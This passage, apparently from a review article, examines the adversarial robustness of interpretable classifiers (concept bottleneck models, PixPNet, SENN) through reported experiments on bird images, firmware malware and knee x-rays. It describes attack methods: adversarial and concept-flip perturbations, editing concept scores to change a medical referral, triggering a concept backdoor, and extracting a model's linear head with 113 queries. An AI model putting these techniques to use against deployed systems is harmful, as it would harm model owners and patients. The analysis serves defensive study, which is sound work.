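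When changes were random rather than chosen by an attacker, the CBM had no advantage on the birds. Zhang and colleagues tested five sizes of latent noise and four numbers of flipped concepts, and the CBM changed its prediction slightly more often than the ordinary classifier in all nine cases. After one flip, the ordinary classifier changed 42.7% of its predictions and the CBM changed 45.0%. After five flips, the figures were 77.7% and 80.1%.

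Zhang and colleagues corrected for making nine comparisons, since each one could show a difference by chance. Only the comparison with five flips remained statistically significant (p = 0.032). They drew their five samples from the same pool of images, and the samples could overlap. The test therefore shows how much the result depends on the choice of images, but not whether it would hold for newly trained models.

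If the generator turns a black wing white, the new picture may show a different species, so a changed prediction can be correct. Zhang and colleagues count any change from the original label as instability, which works better for comparing two classifiers than for measuring how often either is wrong.

On the everyday classes, both classifiers were almost perfectly stable. Even after ten flips, they changed only about 6% of their predictions.

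### What randomized smoothing can guarantee

Surviving one attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee by adding random noise to an input many times, classifying every noisy copy and returning the class with the most votes. If the winner leads by enough, a proof rules out any change within a certain radius that would alter the result. For latent noise of size σ, the radius is

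R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 84% and 16%, the converted values are about 1 and −1, so R is about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues classified 1,000 noisy copies of each image and used cautious estimates of the shares, which makes each guarantee hold with 95% confidence.

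For concepts, the noise flips each one with probability ρ, and the guarantee is a number of flips that an attacker can make without changing the winner of the vote. Even a guarantee against one flip is demanding. With ρ = 0.1, if all the losing votes go to one rival, the winner needs more than 94.4% of the votes.

| Noise on the bird images | Accuracy after smoothing, ordinary and CBM | Average guarantee, ordinary and CBM |
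|---|---|---|
| Latent, σ = 0.01 | 96.2%, 97.4% | 0.0228, 0.0215 |
| Latent, σ = 0.05 | 88.4%, 84.9% | 0.0747, 0.0672 |
| Latent, σ = 0.10 | 81.7%, 77.2% | 0.1034, 0.0918 |
| Latent, σ = 0.30 | 62.4%, 57.1% | 0.1263, 0.1183 |
| Concept flips, ρ = 0.10 | 95.1%, 95.8% | 0.002 flips, 0.001 flips |

The ordinary classifier had the larger latent guarantee at every noise level. Almost no bird image had a guarantee against concept flips with either classifier. On the everyday classes, both classifiers had an average guarantee of about 1.8 flips at ρ = 0.10.

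Smoothing also raised accuracy under the stronger latent attack, from 8% to 16.5% for the ordinary classifier and from 23.5% to 33.5% for the CBM. Smoothing over concepts helped too, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 88.5% for the ordinary classifier and 82.5% for the CBM.

These guarantees apply only to changes inside the generator. An attacker who edits the pixels of a real x-ray can make images that the generator would never produce. A hospital would also need to find a latent vector that reproduces each patient's x-ray before it could use the method.

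Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on PixPNet, a prototype network. PixPNet changed its predictions more often than the ordinary classifier in all four random tests they report. Under the weaker latent noise, for example, it changed them 28.7% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary classifier. With either model, at most 1.75% of the 400 bird images had both a correct prediction and a guarantee against one concept flip.

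### Similar classes and more concepts

To see when a bottleneck helps, Zhang and colleagues added five or ten classes to the everyday set, some closely resembling the original classes and others not. Similar classes generally made predictions less stable, but the CBM was often more stable with them than the ordinary classifier. In one latent-noise test with ten similar classes added, the CBM changed 7.4% of its predictions and the ordinary classifier changed 9.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar, if designers choose the concepts carefully.

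Their results with another network, DenseNet-161, don't support that advice. With ten similar classes added, the DenseNet-based CBM's predictions changed more often than the ordinary DenseNet's in all ten random tests. After ten concept flips, 22.2% of the CBM's predictions had changed, compared with 14.1% of the ordinary network's. Many of the 200 bird species also look alike, and the ResNet-based CBM had no advantage there in the random tests. A developer therefore can't predict from class similarity alone whether a bottleneck will help.

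The number of concepts had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to suggest more concepts for the original ten classes, then flipped ten concepts at random.

| Number of concepts | Predictions changed, ordinary classifier | Predictions changed, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The ordinary classifier doesn't use concepts, yet its rate varied as much as the CBM's. Changing the concept list also changes the generator and how ten flips alter a picture. Ten flips also affect more than half of 18 concepts but just over a quarter of 36. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of giving the classifier more concepts.

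Zhang and colleagues used only generated images and frozen networks, and they didn't test the pixel attacks that Rasheed and colleagues used. Their results with latent attacks are consistent with the earlier finding that CBMs can resist some attacks better. But they didn't test whether adversarial training removes that advantage, as it did in Rasheed and colleagues' experiments on the bird data. Experiments on text models that select passages gave similarly mixed results.

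### Explanation stability as a warning sign

An explanation layer that doesn't stop an attack might still help someone notice it. Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues explored this in *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2026), using malware in the firmware of internet-connected devices. They turned the first 1,024 bytes of each program file into a small greyscale image and trained a SENN with eight concepts to sort the files into benign software, malware and "hackware" (security tools that people can misuse).

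The SENN classified 99.4% of unaltered files correctly, but 97.9% of the files were benign, so labeling every file benign would have been nearly as accurate. Georgiades and colleagues left out SENN's stability penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the full 2018 design. They compared the SENN with an ordinary network of almost the same size, under attacks that changed each byte value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

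| Attack | SENN accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy | Similarity of SENN explanations before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (a single step) | 10.4% | 64.8% | 0.973 |
| PGD | 3.1% | 46.0% | 0.957 |
| MI-FGSM (several steps with momentum) | 3.1% | 44.4% | 0.953 |

The similarity score is the cosine between the two explanation vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Georgiades and colleagues conclude that the attacks mainly disturb the final sum and leave the concepts largely intact. But by the two-line proof, the prediction can't change unless the concept values or relevance scores do.

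Cosine similarity can stay high even when a change in the explanation reverses the prediction. In the earlier knee example, lowering each concept value by 0.03 reversed the decision to refer the patient, yet the cosine between the two lists of values is 0.9996. The firmware model may also have relied mostly on one concept per file, since its accuracy was 98.2% with only the most important concept and 7.9% without it. If one concept dominates an explanation, the vector's direction can hardly change.

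Georgiades and colleagues suggest flagging files whose predictions change while their concepts remain stable. This requires another version of the file for comparison, but an analyst usually has only the file that arrived. For a firmware update, she might have the previous version, but a genuine update changes the bytes too. The researchers don't report how many attacks this check would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

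The check wouldn't require a self-explaining model either. The ordinary network's internal features had a similarity of about 0.99 under all three attacks, and the network was much more accurate than the SENN. Georgiades and colleagues also traced the SENN explanations back to individual bytes and found them less stable under FGSM than explanations from two post-hoc methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

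The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of whether the attacks can make malware look benign, which is what a malware author would want. Nearly all the files are benign, so an accuracy of 3% means the attacks made almost every benign file look suspicious. Georgiades and colleagues say the attacks affected the rarer classes most, but they don't give the rates. They also warn that the altered files might no longer run, and that an attacker who knows about the check could manipulate explanation stability too. The study gives analysts a way to examine an attack they already know about, but little evidence that they could use it to detect others.

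The student preprint by Pepe and colleagues gives a more favourable figure for SENN, but it is weak evidence. They attacked SENN's components separately and in pairs, using 1,000 handwritten digits. At a strength of 25/255, their SENN classified 97% of digits correctly under the worst attack on a pair of components, whereas an ordinary network scored 30%. They took the 30% figure from another paper rather than measuring it themselves. Their attacks on the image also targeted the components' reconstruction errors, not the error of the whole classifier, so a standard attack on the full model might do much more damage.

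### Concept editing and released explanations

Pepe and colleagues also altered the concepts and relevance scores inside the model directly. They suggest that an attacker could do this if a company ran SENN's components on different servers. If a CBM lets users edit its concepts, an attacker could make similar changes without breaking into a server.

An attacker who gains access to a doctor's account could also edit the concept scores. In the knee example, changing joint space narrowing from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the predicted score from 2.5 to 0.9, and the model no longer refers the patient. Even a robust encoder can't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to change the x-ray. Editing could also activate the CAT backdoor, which its designers triggered by overwriting concept scores.

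A hospital can limit this risk by restricting who may edit concepts, recording every change and displaying the original score beside the new one. An altered score is then easier to trace than an altered pixel. But the hospital has to protect the editing screen as carefully as the model.

Releasing explanations can also help outsiders copy the model. An attacker can copy a linear head with simple algebra. If the bird model shows its class scores and lets users edit all 112 concepts, an attacker can set every concept to 0 and then set them to 1 one at a time. These 113 settings reveal every weight in the head for all 200 species. If users can't edit the concepts, 113 photographs with sufficiently different concept scores would provide enough equations to solve for the weights. Rounding the scores makes the copy less exact, and if the model shows only the winning species, the attacker needs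 many more queries.

Copying the encoder is harder, but released concepts probably help an attacker do that too. For each photograph submitted, the model returns 112 concept scores instead of a single species name, and the attacker can use those scores as training labels for an imitation. These counts don't show how many fewer photographs the attacker would need, and neither Rasheed and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested model copying or direct editing of a CBM's concepts.

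An attacker with a good copy of the model can search for damaging images in private and then try them on the original. Rasheed and colleagues already assumed an attacker who knew the whole model, so copying wouldn't make their results worse, but it would bring an outsider closer to having that knowledge.

Baniecki and Biecek also suggest that attackers might target the tools that generate and label concepts for newer CBMs, such as the label-free ones.

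Hiding the concept scores would make copying the model harder, but it would prevent users from checking them. A hospital could instead show its doctors the full explanation, keep an internal record of it, and give outside users only the predicted class.
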